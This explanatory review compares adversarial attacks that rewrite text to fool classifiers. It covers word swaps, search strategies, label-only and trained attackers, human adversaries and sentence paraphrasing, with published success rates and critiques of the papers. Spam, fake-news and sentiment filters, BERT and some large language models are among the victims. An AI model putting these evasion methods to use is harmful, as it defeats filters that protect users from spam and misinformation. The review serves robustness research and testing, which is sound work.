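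Gradients don't guide the sentence step because a paraphrase usually has a different number of words from the original. If a 12-word sentence is cut to 9 words, every later word moves forward three places, and the gradient computed for position 30 now belongs to the word at position 27. Swapping one word for another doesn't move the other words. A paraphrase also changes many embeddings at once, while a gradient is reliable only for small changes.

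Lingfei Wu, one of the paper's authors, said in TechTalks' *If AI can read, then plain text can be weaponized* (2019) that the search "provides theoretical guarantees that it's the best search you can find". The guarantee for greedy search ensures only a share of the best possible gain, and it assumes that the search compares every available change at each step. The word step compares changes to only five words, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it even for a network with diminishing returns.

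### An invented example

The following review, its paraphrases and all the scores are invented. The target class is "negative", and the victim model gives it a score of 0.04 for the original text:

"The staff were friendly and the noodles tasted great. I would happily come back with my family."

The attack has two paraphrases of each sentence and tries them one at a time.

| Sentence replaced | Paraphrase | Score for "negative" |
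|---|---|---|
| First | The people were nice and the noodles were good. | 0.21 |
| First | The staff was kind, and the noodles tasted wonderful. | 0.03 |
| Second | I'd come back with my family. | 0.15 |
| Second | I'd like to bring my family here again. | 0.09 |

It keeps the paraphrase that scores 0.21. One sentence out of two already exceeds the allowance of 20%, so the sentence step ends there.

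Next, the attack computes the gradients for the new text. Suppose the five largest belong to "nice", "good", "happily", "noodles" and "family". After filtering, "nice" can become "pleasant" or "decent", "good" can become "fine" or "okay", "happily" can become "gladly", "noodles" can become "pasta", and "family" has no candidates left. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 36 texts. The highest score, 0.74, goes to this one:

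"The people were decent and the noodles were okay. I would gladly come back with my family."

The attack stops after swapping 3 of the 17 words, because the score has passed 0.7. A reader would still call the review positive, so the model's answer is a real error. But the review now calls the noodles "okay", where the original said they "tasted great". The word filter allowed this because it compared "okay" only with "good", which the sentence step had already put in place of "great".

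### The victims and the rival attacks

Lei and colleagues attacked the convolutional network and the LSTM described in the previous section. Both start from word2vec embeddings, a standard set at the time. Fine-tuned transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, and large language models prompted to pick a label, have since replaced both kinds of network.

The networks had three tasks:

- **News:** telling real articles from fake ones, in a collection of 6,336 articles of which 1,000 were for testing.
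- **Spam:** filtering the 75,419 emails of a public collection from 2007, with 10% held out for testing.
- **Yelp:** sorting reviews into positive and negative, with 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing.

The later version of the paper counts one-star reviews as negative and five-star reviews as positive. The version submitted for review, *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, counts one or two stars as negative and three or four as positive. It is therefore unclear whether the test included lukewarm reviews, which are presumably easier to make the classifier mislabel.

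*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the two rival attacks, a greedy word search. At each step, the search tries up to 15 neighbours for each word in the text and makes the single swap that raises the score most. It has the same stopping score of 0.7 and language-model limit of 2 as Lei and colleagues' later attack, but can change up to half the words. On Yelp reviews, the greedy attack reduced the accuracy of Kuleshov and colleagues' LSTM from 95.3% to 24.0%, while picking the replacements at random reduced it only to 94.5%.

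Lei and colleagues describe this attack as altering up to 50% of the words for a success rate of 30%. Those figures are its weakest results, from the convolutional network on news and spam. The Yelp figures above give a success rate of about 75%.

TextAttack, a software library of text attacks, includes a version of the greedy search with changes that affect its results. It leaves very common words such as "the" unchanged, and it tries to bring the original class's score below 0.7. Kuleshov and colleagues wanted the wrong class to reach 0.7, which with two classes means lowering the original class's score to 0.3. A text whose original class still scores 0.69 would count as a success in TextAttack, although the label hasn't changed.

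The other rival is the 2018 gradient attack by Gong and colleagues. *TextBugger* (2018) describes the general technique, which is to move the text's embeddings in the direction that most increases the model's error, then replace each word with the one nearest to its new position. This is fast, but the nearest word may be far from that position and needn't be a synonym. A survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), judged the results of Gong and colleagues' attack less readable than those of another embedding-based attack.

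### How often the attack succeeded

The table gives each network's accuracy before and after the attacks, from which the success rates can be calculated. Lei and colleagues' attack could change up to 20% of the words, as well as sentences up to a separate limit, while the greedy attack could change up to 50% of the words but no sentences. Lei and colleagues reran the greedy attack with their own word candidates, and also quoted the accuracies that Kuleshov and colleagues had reported for their own networks.

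| Task and network | Before | After Lei and colleagues' attack | Success rate | After greedy attack, rerun | After greedy attack, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, convolutional | 93.1% | 35.4% | 62% | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Spam, convolutional | 99.1% | 48.6% | 51% | 63.5% | 64.5% |
| Yelp, convolutional | 93.6% | 23.1% | 75% | 41.2% | 39.0% |
| News, LSTM | 93.3% | 16.5% | 82% | 22.8% | 37.0% |
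| Spam, LSTM | 99.7% | 31.1% | 69% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4% | 30.0% | 69% | 29.2% | 24.0% |

Lei and colleagues write that their attack flips more predictions with fewer word changes, which is true of five rows of the table. On Yelp reviews with the LSTM, the greedy attack did slightly better in the rerun and clearly better in the original report, though it was allowed to change far more words.

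The lead over the rerun greedy attack also depends heavily on the network. It is 35, 15 and 18 percentage points for the convolutional network, but only about 6 points for the LSTM on news and spam, and slightly negative on Yelp. Dropout probably explains part of this. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Lei and colleagues left it on in the convolutional network, so the same text can get a different score each time. They point out that this noise can hide the effect of a single swap, while the effect of five swaps at once is large enough to notice. The greedy attack is therefore at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have against a classifier with dropout off. The paper has no results for the convolutional network with dropout off.

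To compare the searches alone, Lei and colleagues ran all three attacks without sentence paraphrases on the convolutional network. Each attack used the same candidates and could change at most 20% of the words.

| Task | Greedy (Kuleshov) | Gradient (Gong) | Five at a time (Lei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4%, 1.46 s | 12.8%, 0.21 s | 45.4%, 0.31 s |
| Spam | 24.9%, 0.33 s | 3.4%, 0.05 s | 45.3%, 0.09 s |
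| Yelp | 45.0%, 0.21 s | 9.1%, 0.03 s | 55.9%, 0.05 s |

Searching five words at a time succeeded most often and took about a quarter of the greedy attack's time. The gradient attack was faster still but rarely worked. When the attacks could change at most 5% of the words, their success rates ranked in the same order on every task. On Yelp, for example, the five-word search succeeded on 20.7% of the reviews, the greedy attack on 12.7% and the gradient attack on 4.2%. Dropout was on in this comparison too, so noise may again explain part of the five-word search's lead over the greedy attack.

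### How much the sentence paraphrases add

A rough comparison of the two tables suggests that, for the convolutional network, adding sentence paraphrases to the word step raised the success rate from 45% to 62% on news, from 45% to 51% on spam and from 56% to 75% on Yelp. The gain was smallest on spam, even though the attack could rewrite 60% of the sentences there.

However, differences of a few points between the tables mean little. On news, the greedy attack succeeds 28.4% of the time in the second table, but its accuracies in the first table imply a success rate of only 24%, even though it was allowed to change more words there. Allowing more changes can't hurt a greedy search, so the gap must come from dropout noise or from a difference in how Lei and colleagues ran or counted the two tests.

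For the LSTM, they varied both the share of words the attack could change and the share of sentences it could paraphrase. Paraphrases helped most when the attack could change few words. On Yelp, the attack succeeded on only about 5% of reviews when it could change up to 10% of the words. Letting it first paraphrase up to 60% of the sentences raised the success rate to almost 60%. That sentence limit is three times the one in the main Yelp test, and rewording more than half of a review's sentences creates many more chances for its meaning to drift.

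### What happened to the meaning

The paper and its appendix include seven different texts rewritten by this attack. In four of them, the attack clearly changed at least one statement or request.

| Text | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| News report on the 2016 Brussels bombings | five men "played a part" in the bombings | five people "took a shot" in the bombings |
| Advertisement for human growth hormone | "the primary hormone" | "the primary estrogen" |
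| Email about building disc images | "I can reliably build" | "you are able to build" |
| Message on a programming mailing list | "Please consult" (a book) | "Contact" (its author) |

The advertisement now gives the wrong hormone, since growth hormone isn't an oestrogen. In the email about disc images, the rewrite turns a statement about what the writer could do into one about the reader. It also drops "reliably" without marking the deletion, though the word appears in the versions of the same email printed for the two rival attacks.

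The changes in the other three texts are milder. The suspect in the police chase no longer tries to enter the house "through the back door". A review of a Starbucks keeps its meaning but becomes ungrammatical, with a comparison that now ends "as a place on an Linq promenade does". In the dog-groomer review, the one reworded sentence compares prices with "the big names below" instead of the conglomerates "out there". The paper is inconsistent about how well this last rewrite worked, giving its negative score as 100% in one place and 93% in another.

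These changes probably don't affect the correct class of the emails and reviews. An advertisement for growth hormone is still spam even if it gets the hormone wrong. News is less clear, because the classifier is supposed to separate true reports from false ones. Altering the facts in a true report may make it less true, so "fake" is no longer as clearly the wrong label.

The rival attacks distorted the meaning of the same texts much more, partly because the greedy attack could change half the words. It turned the 31 people killed in the Brussels report into 26 wounded, and the three airport attackers into twelve. The Starbucks reviewer advised stopping by "if" you are on the Strip, and the gradient attack changed "if" to "unless". It still failed to flip the label in five of its six samples. Kuleshov and colleagues had listed similar errors in their own attack. In a headline that included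 "isis claim responsibility for shooting", it changed "shooting" to "filming" in one case and "ceasefire" in another. They attributed such errors to words with several senses and to faulty embeddings.

Lei and colleagues expected sentence paraphrasing to avoid these problems, and wrote that sentence-level attacks "almost perfectly preserve the original meaning". They didn't test this separately, and two of the four errors in the table came from sentence paraphrasing. Their talk slides show that "I can" had already become "you are able to" in the email about disc images after the sentence step, before any word swaps. The change from "Please consult" to "Contact" must also come from a sentence paraphrase, because the word step always replaces one word with one word.

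Wu told TechTalks that human evaluators found it very hard to see a difference in meaning between the originals and the rewrites. But in the paper's test, five readers saw texts from the complete attack and judged only which class each text belonged to and how likely it was that a human had written it.

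## Replacing single words and searching the combinations

Replacing single words is the most studied way to attack a text classifier. Most of these attacks don't use gradients, as Lei and colleagues' word step does, so the attacker needs only the victim model's output. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) treats choosing substitutes and searching the combinations as separate steps, and an attacker can pair any source of substitutes with any search method. The source affects the meaning more than the search method does, while the search method largely determines the number of queries.

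### Where the substitutes come from

The simplest source of substitutes is WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense. PWWS, an attack that Ren and colleagues published in 2019, uses it. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that the synonym often belongs to a sense of the word that doesn't fit the context.

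TextFooler (Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses counter-fitted embeddings, which are word embeddings further adjusted to move the cosine similarity of synonyms towards 1 and that of antonyms towards 0. It considers a word's 50 nearest neighbours as possible replacements. Because each word has only one embedding for all its senses, this method can also pick a synonym for the wrong sense. In one film review, it changed "the story was just pointless" to "the story was righteous vain".

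Zang and colleagues choose replacement words using sememes, the smallest units of meaning in linguistics. The HowNet database uses about 2,000 sememes to label each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words. One word may replace another if any sense of the first has the same sememes as any sense of the second. The labels are coarse, so words that merely belong to the same category can count as equivalent.

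The fourth source is a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The attacks BERT-Attack and BAE (both 2020) take the 48 or 50 words that BERT ranks as most likely at a given position. These words fit the context but may mean something else. Hauser and colleagues give the example "Today was a good day", where "bad" would fit as well as "good".

The table shows how a substitute from each source can change the phrase "a movie with a poor script", from a negative review. The first three substitutes come from attacks by Liu and colleagues, and the last is invented. The attacks also changed other words and made the classifier label the review positive.

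| Source | Substitute for "poor" | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | short | "Poor" can mean insufficient, as in a poor salary, but not here |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | needy | "Poor" can mean lacking money, but not here |
| Sememes | wrenching | A wrenching script is a moving one, which is closer to praise |
| Masked language model (invented) | great | The word fits the gap but reverses the verdict |

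The sources also differ in how many substitutes they provide. For short film-review sentences, Zang and colleagues counted an average of 3.1 substitutes per word from WordNet, 3.3 from embeddings filtered by a language model, and 11.0 from sememes. With ten replaceable words, 3 substitutes each allow about a million combinations, and 11 each allow about 62 billion. In a sentence about someone breaking a pie dish, WordNet had no substitutes for "pie". The embeddings gave "tart" but also "shoemaker", and HowNet gave 63 words, including "cake", "ham" and "popcorn". Zang and colleagues consider many of the 63 appropriate. They do fit the sentence, but replacing "pie" with "popcorn" changes its meaning.

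A larger supply of substitutes makes the attack succeed more often. Against BERT on these sentences, the same search succeeded 80.9% of the time with WordNet and 91.2% with sememes. When Zang and colleagues loosened the similarity limits on embeddings to get more substitutes, success rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful rewrites that people still put in the original class fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

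Many of the substitutes that work are rare words. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the victim model's training data. On Yelp reviews, the median word that TextFooler replaced occurred 4,240 times, and the median substitute only 19 times. For PWWS the figures were 5,715 and 13. BERT-Attack's substitutes were much more common, with figures of 4,521 and 3,398. The other attacks therefore probably succeed partly by using words that the classifier has had little chance to learn.

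### Ranking the words first

TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE all save queries by ranking the words before replacing any. To find out how important a word is, the attack deletes or hides it and runs the victim model again:

importance of word i = P(text) − P(text without word i),

where P is the model's confidence in the correct class. The attack then tries the substitutes for the most important word, keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, and works down the list until the label changes. PWWS also takes into account how much each word's best synonym lowers the confidence, so it favours important words that have an effective substitute.

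Suppose a text has 100 words with three substitutes each, and the attack changes ten of them. Ranking the words by deleting each in turn takes 100 queries, and trying the substitutes for the ten words takes 30, or 130 in total. A full greedy search, which tries every remaining swap at every step, would need 300 + 297 + … + 273 = 2,865 queries.

The disadvantage is that the attack fixes the order in which it replaces words in advance and doesn't revise its choices. Deleting words one at a time can also hide their importance. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "magnificent", deleting either word may hardly change the classifier's output because the other remains, so both can rank low.

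Hauser and colleagues ran all four attacks on BERT classifiers, using news items sorted by topic (AG News) and Yelp reviews of at most 80 words.

| Attack | Substitutes per word | Main filters | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours | word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | 65.0% | 92.2% |
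| BERT-Attack | 48 proposals from BERT | sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 50 proposals from BERT | sentence similarity at least 0.936 | 14.3% | 31.5% |

BAE's stricter filter accounts for most of the large gap between it and BERT-Attack, since the two are otherwise similar. The table therefore doesn't show which attack has the best search.

### Genetic and particle-swarm search

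A ranking attack works on one rewrite at a time, while the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues (2018) maintains a population of rewrites, typically 60. In each round it combines pairs of high-scoring rewrites, taking each word from one or the other, and then makes another swap in the result. This search can find two swaps that work only together, because a swap that is useless by itself may stay in the population until the other is added.

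Zang and colleagues use particle-swarm search, an optimisation method modelled on flocking birds. Their swarm consists of 60 rewrites, called particles, and runs for up to 20 rounds:

1. Each particle starts as the original text with one random swap.
2. The search records the best version that each particle has reached so far, and the best version overall. The best version is the one with the highest probability for the target class.
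3. If any particle changes the label, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, each particle may copy words from its own best version and then from the overall best. The chance of the first falls from 80% to 20% over the rounds, and the chance of the second rises from 20% to 80%. The swarm therefore spreads out early and gathers around the best version later.
5. Some particles get another random swap, which becomes less likely the more words have already changed.

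When a particle does copy, it decides separately for each word, with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). The number v belongs to that word and changes in every round:

new v = ω × old v + (1 − ω) × (a + b),

where ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2. In the printed rule, a is 1 if the particle already has the same word as its own best version and −1 if it doesn't, and b does the same for the overall best. For a word that differs from both, v drifts towards −2 and the chance of copying towards 12%. The particle would then be least likely to copy the very words it lacks. The signs are probably a misprint, since reversing them gives 88%.

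The swarm did better than the genetic search in Zang and colleagues' tests. With WordNet substitutes against BERT, the swarm succeeded on 96.2% of IMDB film reviews and the genetic search on 92.9%. On the shorter film-review sentences, the rates were 80.9% and 78.4%. The paper gives identical figures for the swarm with embeddings and the genetic search with sememes, on all six combinations of target model and dataset. At least one of those rows is almost certainly a copying error, so the comparison between the two searches is unreliable for embedding and sememe substitutes.

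### Local search

Liu and colleagues' local search also works on one rewrite at a time, but it can correct earlier choices. Take the sentence "I love this movie", with "like" and "favor" as substitutes for "love", and "film" and "picture" for "movie". If the current rewrite is "I like this movie", the search considers three kinds of change:

- inserting a substitution, which gives "I like this film" or "I like this picture"
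- deleting one, which brings back "I love this movie"
- exchanging one, which gives "I favor this movie"

Greedy search runs the victim model on every candidate substitution, makes the one that raises the score most, and repeats this until the label changes or no substitution helps. Because each substitution changes only one word, a step takes about one query per available substitute. If the score is a probability and every step must raise it by at least ε, there can be at most 1/ε steps. With 300 substitutes and ε = 0.01, the upper limit is about 30,000 queries, though the search usually stops far sooner.

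Liu and colleagues prove a bound for any rewrite S that none of these changes can improve. If C is the best possible rewrite and f is the score, then

2 f(S) + f(all substitutes not in S) ≥ f(C) + a correction.

The correction depends on how far f departs from diminishing returns. If f has diminishing returns, the correction is never negative, and either S or the set of unused substitutes scores at least a third of the maximum. Liu and colleagues raise this bound to a half when some word has three or more substitutes, because the unused substitutes would then put two words in the same place, and their method scores such impossible texts as 0.

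This last step has a flaw. In the example, adding "favor" to the set {like} makes the text impossible, so the score drops to 0. Adding "favor" to {like, film, picture} changes nothing, because that text is already impossible. Diminishing returns would require the addition to raise the score at least as much for the smaller set as for the larger one, but here it lowers the score only for the smaller set. Scoring impossible texts as 0 therefore rules out diminishing returns whenever two words have two substitutes each. Without this convention, the proof does give a guarantee of one half if adding a substitute never lowers the score, but greedy search has the same guarantee under those conditions.

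Real classifiers rarely show diminishing returns, so the argument for local search depends on experiments. Liu and colleagues replaced the original search in several published attacks with local search and kept the substitutes and filters the same. The texts had 10 to 100 words, and a rewrite counted as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words.

| Original search | Victim and texts | Original: success, queries | Local search: success, queries |
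|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | BERT, film-review sentences | 89.4%, 1,642 | 89.6%, 344 |
| Particle swarm | BERT, IMDB reviews | 94.8%, 5,375 | 94.2%, 4,332 |
| Genetic | LSTM, IMDB reviews | 94.6%, 2,257 | 99.3%, 665 |
| TextFooler's ranking | BERT, film-review sentences | 78.6%, 128 | 92.9%, 614 |
| PWWS's ranking | two-way LSTM, IMDB reviews | 87.8%, 153 | 92.3%, 579 |

Local search succeeds as often as the swarm search, or nearly as often, with fewer queries. It succeeds more often than the genetic search, also with fewer queries. It succeeds more often than the ranking attacks too, but needs about four or five times as many queries. On the IMDB reviews, it needs only slightly fewer queries than the swarm search, probably because each step takes many queries when texts are longer and have many sememe substitutes.

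### When the attacker sees only the label

All these searches rely on confidence scores. Label-only attacks work without access to them, so they first replace random words with synonyms until the victim model gives a wrong answer. This usually mangles the text badly. The attacks then put original words back, as long as the answer stays wrong, and look for closer synonyms for the words they can't restore.

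Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, describe a version for attackers with few queries. Their attack picks a random word that is still changed, proposes another synonym, and calculates how promising the new text is before running the victim model. The calculation combines two things:

- **Quality:** a weighted sum of similarity to the original (0.25), reduction in the number of changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10). Other programs compute these, so they cost no queries.
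- **Chance of fooling the model:** a score for the position of the word, based on how often changes there have appeared in successful rewrites so far.

LBA usually rejects an unpromising text without using a query on it, but it sometimes accepts one so that it doesn't get stuck near its starting point. This follows Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. In a test on film-review sentences, 22% of the accepted texts fooled BERT when LBA used quality alone, and 29% when it used both parts.

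The table gives the results against BERT for the smallest query budget on each kind of text. "Next best" is the rival label-only attack that changed the fewest words.

| Texts | Queries allowed | Success, all label-only attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, next best | Success, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 13.7% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
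| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40.3% |

The label-only attacks all have the same success rate because they use the same random start, and each attack counts as a success as soon as that start fools the classifier. LBA improves on the others by leaving more of the text intact.

TextFooler does much worse here, although it has access to confidence scores. It uses many of its queries on ranking, and its rewrites have to pass similarity filters, while the random start has no minimum similarity. The 90.7% success rate therefore includes rewrites that TextFooler would have rejected, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

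Guo and colleagues also attacked three large language models. With 50 queries per film-review sentence, the label-only attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against LLaMA 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against a small version of GPT-4o. With 200 queries per Yelp review, the success rates, in the same order, were 63.1%, 74.7% and 50.7%. Against the GPT-4o model, LBA had to change about a fifth of the words.

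Guo and colleagues give an example of a high-quality rewrite in which LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks" in a review of a Mexican restaurant. Ten volunteers gave only 70.4% of LBA's rewritten film-review sentences their original label.

### Training the attacker

Another way to save queries is to train a model in advance to propose good substitutes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed a learned attack alongside a greedy one in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which needs the victim model's confidence scores, trains part of BERT by reinforcement learning. During training, the attacker replaces random words and receives a reward equal to the drop in the victim's confidence in the correct class. To attack a text, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one, takes the top three, and tries up to 40 learned proposals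 for each.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the second sentence. It targeted BERT classifiers for two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of source as the training data ("matched") and one from different kinds ("mismatched"). The table gives the share of texts that each classifier still labelled correctly after the attack, and the average number of queries.

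| Test set | Trained attacker | Same attacker, untrained | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.0%, 13 queries | 5.7%, 18 queries | 4.0%, 60 queries |
| MNLI, matched | 0.9%, 15 queries | 3.0%, 14 queries | 9.6%, 78 queries |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.8%, 16 queries | 2.1%, 32 queries | 8.3%, 86 queries |

The query counts exclude training, when the attacker had to run the same victim model on many texts. Training also explains only a small part of the success, since the untrained attacker already left at most 5.7% of the texts correctly classified. A more likely reason is that the attack can use almost anything as a substitute. It has no grammar filter, and although the reward can include similarity to the original, Chen and colleagues gave that part no weight. One of their examples changes "those people." to "those peopleg", replacing the full stop with a letter. This reveals a weakness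 in the classifier, but it introduces a typing error rather than rewording the text.

### Choosing a search for a given budget

An attacker who can't query the target classifier has to rely on a stand-in model. When Liu and colleagues rewrote film-review sentences to fool a bidirectional LSTM, about 36% of the rewrites also fooled BERT.

When an attacker can see confidence scores but can make only a few hundred queries or fewer, ranking is the practical choice for all but the shortest texts. In a text of 100 words with three substitutes each, local search would need 300 queries to choose its first swap. Ranking takes about one query per word before the first replacement, so it too is limited when queries are few. In tests by Guo and colleagues, TextFooler's success on film-review sentences rose from 13.7% with 50 queries to 51.9% with 100 and 73.2% with 150. On the longer Yelp reviews, it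 took 600 queries to reach 80.1%. If the attacker plans to attack the same model many times, training may be worthwhile, because the effort is spread over all the texts.

With several hundred queries or more, local search is usually better, since it succeeds more often than ranking and rarely less often than the population-based searches. The present figures give little reason to use population-based searches, except perhaps on long texts with many substitutes, where the swarm's success rate was slightly higher for a similar number of queries. If the classifier returns only labels, a method like LBA makes the best use of a small number of queries.

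Unlike someone attacking a paid service, someone testing their own classifier needs only computing time to run more queries. A weak search makes the classifier look more robust than it is, so the tester should prefer local search to ranking, or use a gradient-guided search, since they have the model itself.

### How people choose substitutes

People can also do the searching. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which 43 paid online workers tried to fool RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could only replace single words and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. After every change they saw the model's new confidence, and colours showed how important each word was to its prediction.

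The online workers succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in a practice round without the rules on meaning and grammar. Researchers with experience in language processing did worse than the workers. Other readers judged that only 58% of the workers' successful rewrites kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four automatic attacks.

The workers' successful rewrites that kept the sentiment took 10.9 queries on average, compared with 293 for BAE, 515 for TextFooler, 3,558 for a genetic attack and 140,956 for the swarm with sememes. However, the 10.9 excludes the queries used to colour words by importance, one per word. IMDB reviews average 234 words according to Zang and colleagues, so including these queries would bring the workers' total much closer to BAE's.

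Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, analysed the rewrites that had kept the sentiment, and found several differences from the automatic attacks:

- **Common words:** people's substitutes were typically about 1.8 times rarer than the words they replaced. TextFooler's were about 12 times rarer.
- **Similar meanings:** people's substitutes were closer to the originals in embedding space than those of any automatic attack except the genetic one.
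- **Words that express sentiment:** these made up 23% of the words that people replaced, compared with 16% to 22% for the automatic attacks.
- **Position:** people made more changes near the beginning and end of a review. Changes there didn't affect the model's confidence noticeably more than changes in the middle.

People who replaced more important words tended to succeed more often, but the correlation was modest, at 0.26. Participants showed almost no tendency to replace the most important words first, and Mozes and colleagues can't tell whether they used the colours at all. Early changes moved the model's confidence most, and changes after about the sixth attempt had much less effect.

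## Rewriting whole sentences, from translation models to large language models

Swapping one word for another leaves a sentence's structure unchanged, so word-level attacks can't find classifier mistakes that depend on structure. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) made a sentiment classifier misjudge "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" by rewriting it as "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". No series of synonym swaps would produce that sentence. Sentence rewriting can also replace a phrase with one of a different length, such as "is resulting in" with "has caused", and it still works when the important words have no good synonyms.

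A rewritten sentence is harder to compare with the original than one with a few swapped words. A reader can check swapped words against the originals one by one, but in a rewrite the positions no longer match, and most of the words may differ even if the meaning is the same. A missing clause leaves no visible gap, so the reader has to work out what each version claims. Edit distance doesn't help much either, because deleting "not" changes only a few characters but reverses the meaning.

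### Paraphrasing to a chosen structure

The simplest automatic paraphraser translates a sentence into another language and back, but its output tends to keep the original structure and change only some of the words. Iyyer and colleagues therefore trained a network that takes a sentence and the structure its paraphrase should have. They used ParaNMT-50M, the collection of sentence pairs that the sentence step in Lei and colleagues' attack also relies on. They labelled the pairs with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. The network then learned to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, given the other's structure.

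An attacker supplies only a template, the top two levels of the grammatical tree. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. One network expands the template into a full tree, and a second generates a paraphrase to fit it. A filter then discards paraphrases that share too few word sequences with the original or whose embeddings are too different from the original's.

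The target classifiers were LSTMs that judged either the sentiment of film-review sentences or how one sentence relates logically to another. For each text, the attack tried ten templates picked at random from the 20 most common. The comparison attack tried the ten most probable back-translations.

| Task | Paraphraser | Texts with at least one successful rewrite | Successful rewrites that kept their label |
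|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Templates | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Sentiment | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| Sentence relations | Templates | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Sentence relations | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% |

The last column comes from crowd workers, who labelled samples of 100 successful rewrites. Templates fooled the classifiers much more often, but people gave nearly a quarter of the successful template rewrites a different label from the original, so those may not be real classifier errors.

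In a separate test, the workers judged meaning instead of labels. For 100 template paraphrases that had passed the filter, 18.3% of their ratings were "not a paraphrase", and another 19.3% were "ungrammatical paraphrase". The share rated "not a paraphrase" may well be higher among rewrites that fool a classifier, since a classifier's output is more likely to change when the meaning changes.

### Replacement rules from back-translation

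Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewordings that fool a model on many texts. They translated sentences into Portuguese and French and back, and used the translation models' probabilities to estimate how well each result preserved the meaning. When a paraphrase changed the target model's answer, they generalised the edit into a rule, such as replacing "movie" with "film" or contracting "What is" to "What's". They kept only rules that they estimated would preserve the meaning in at least 90% of cases.

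They then selected a set of rules that fool the victim often and overlap little. A rule adds less when the rules already chosen flip the victim's predictions on the same texts, so this selection problem is submodular, unlike the search for the best rewrite of a single text.

Each rule flips only a few answers. With a sentiment classifier, changing "movie" to "film" made 2% of the originally correct answers wrong, and changing "is" to "was" made 4% wrong. In a model that answers questions about pictures, changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2%, and four such rules together flipped more than 10%. These rates are low compared with those of attacks that search for the best rewrite of each text. But the rules describe ordinary variation in English, so users will run into the same errors without trying.

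Ribeiro and colleagues also tested individual rewrites. They gave each of 100 correctly classified texts per task to three crowd workers, who had ten attempts at a rewrite and could see whether each one changed the model's answer. A rewrite counted as a success only if at least ten other workers gave it a median rating of 4 or more out of 5 for similarity in meaning. On film-review sentences, the program's top-ranked rewrite succeeded in 26% of cases and the workers' own rewrites in 25%. When workers picked from the program's top five rewrites, the rate rose to 33%, because the program had often ranked a worse rewrite above a good one.

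The program also changed these sentences much less than people did, by an average of 9 characters compared with 43. Back-translation therefore covered only a small part of the rewrites that a person would consider paraphrases.

### Searching among sentence codes

Another way to rewrite a sentence is to turn it into numbers, change the numbers slightly and turn them back into words. Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator, which produces a sentence from a list of numbers called a code, and an inverter, which finds the code for a given sentence. If G is the generator, I the inverter and f the victim model, the attack on text x looks for the code z that

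minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

It finds the closest code whose sentence changes the victim model's output. Every code is meant to produce a grammatical sentence, and neighbouring codes are meant to produce sentences with similar meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues objected that such generators are hard to train for text, and that sentences from nearby codes don't necessarily mean the same thing.

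Later text models have largely removed the first problem. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses a ready-made autoencoder with a billion parameters, trained to compress sentences into codes and reconstruct them. The attack randomly samples codes around the original sentence's code, turns each one into a sentence and runs the victim classifier on it. Reinforcement learning then moves the sampling centre towards the codes that did the most damage, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the original code.

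The victims here were six versions of image-segmentation models, which mark the part of a picture that answers a query such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" An attack succeeded if it reduced the overlap between the marked area and the correct area by at least 10% and the rewrite passed an automatic test of meaning and form. On up to 300 queries from one dataset, SPARTA succeeded 24% to 45% of the time, depending on the victim. Asking a language model for simple paraphrases succeeded 19% to 25% of the time.

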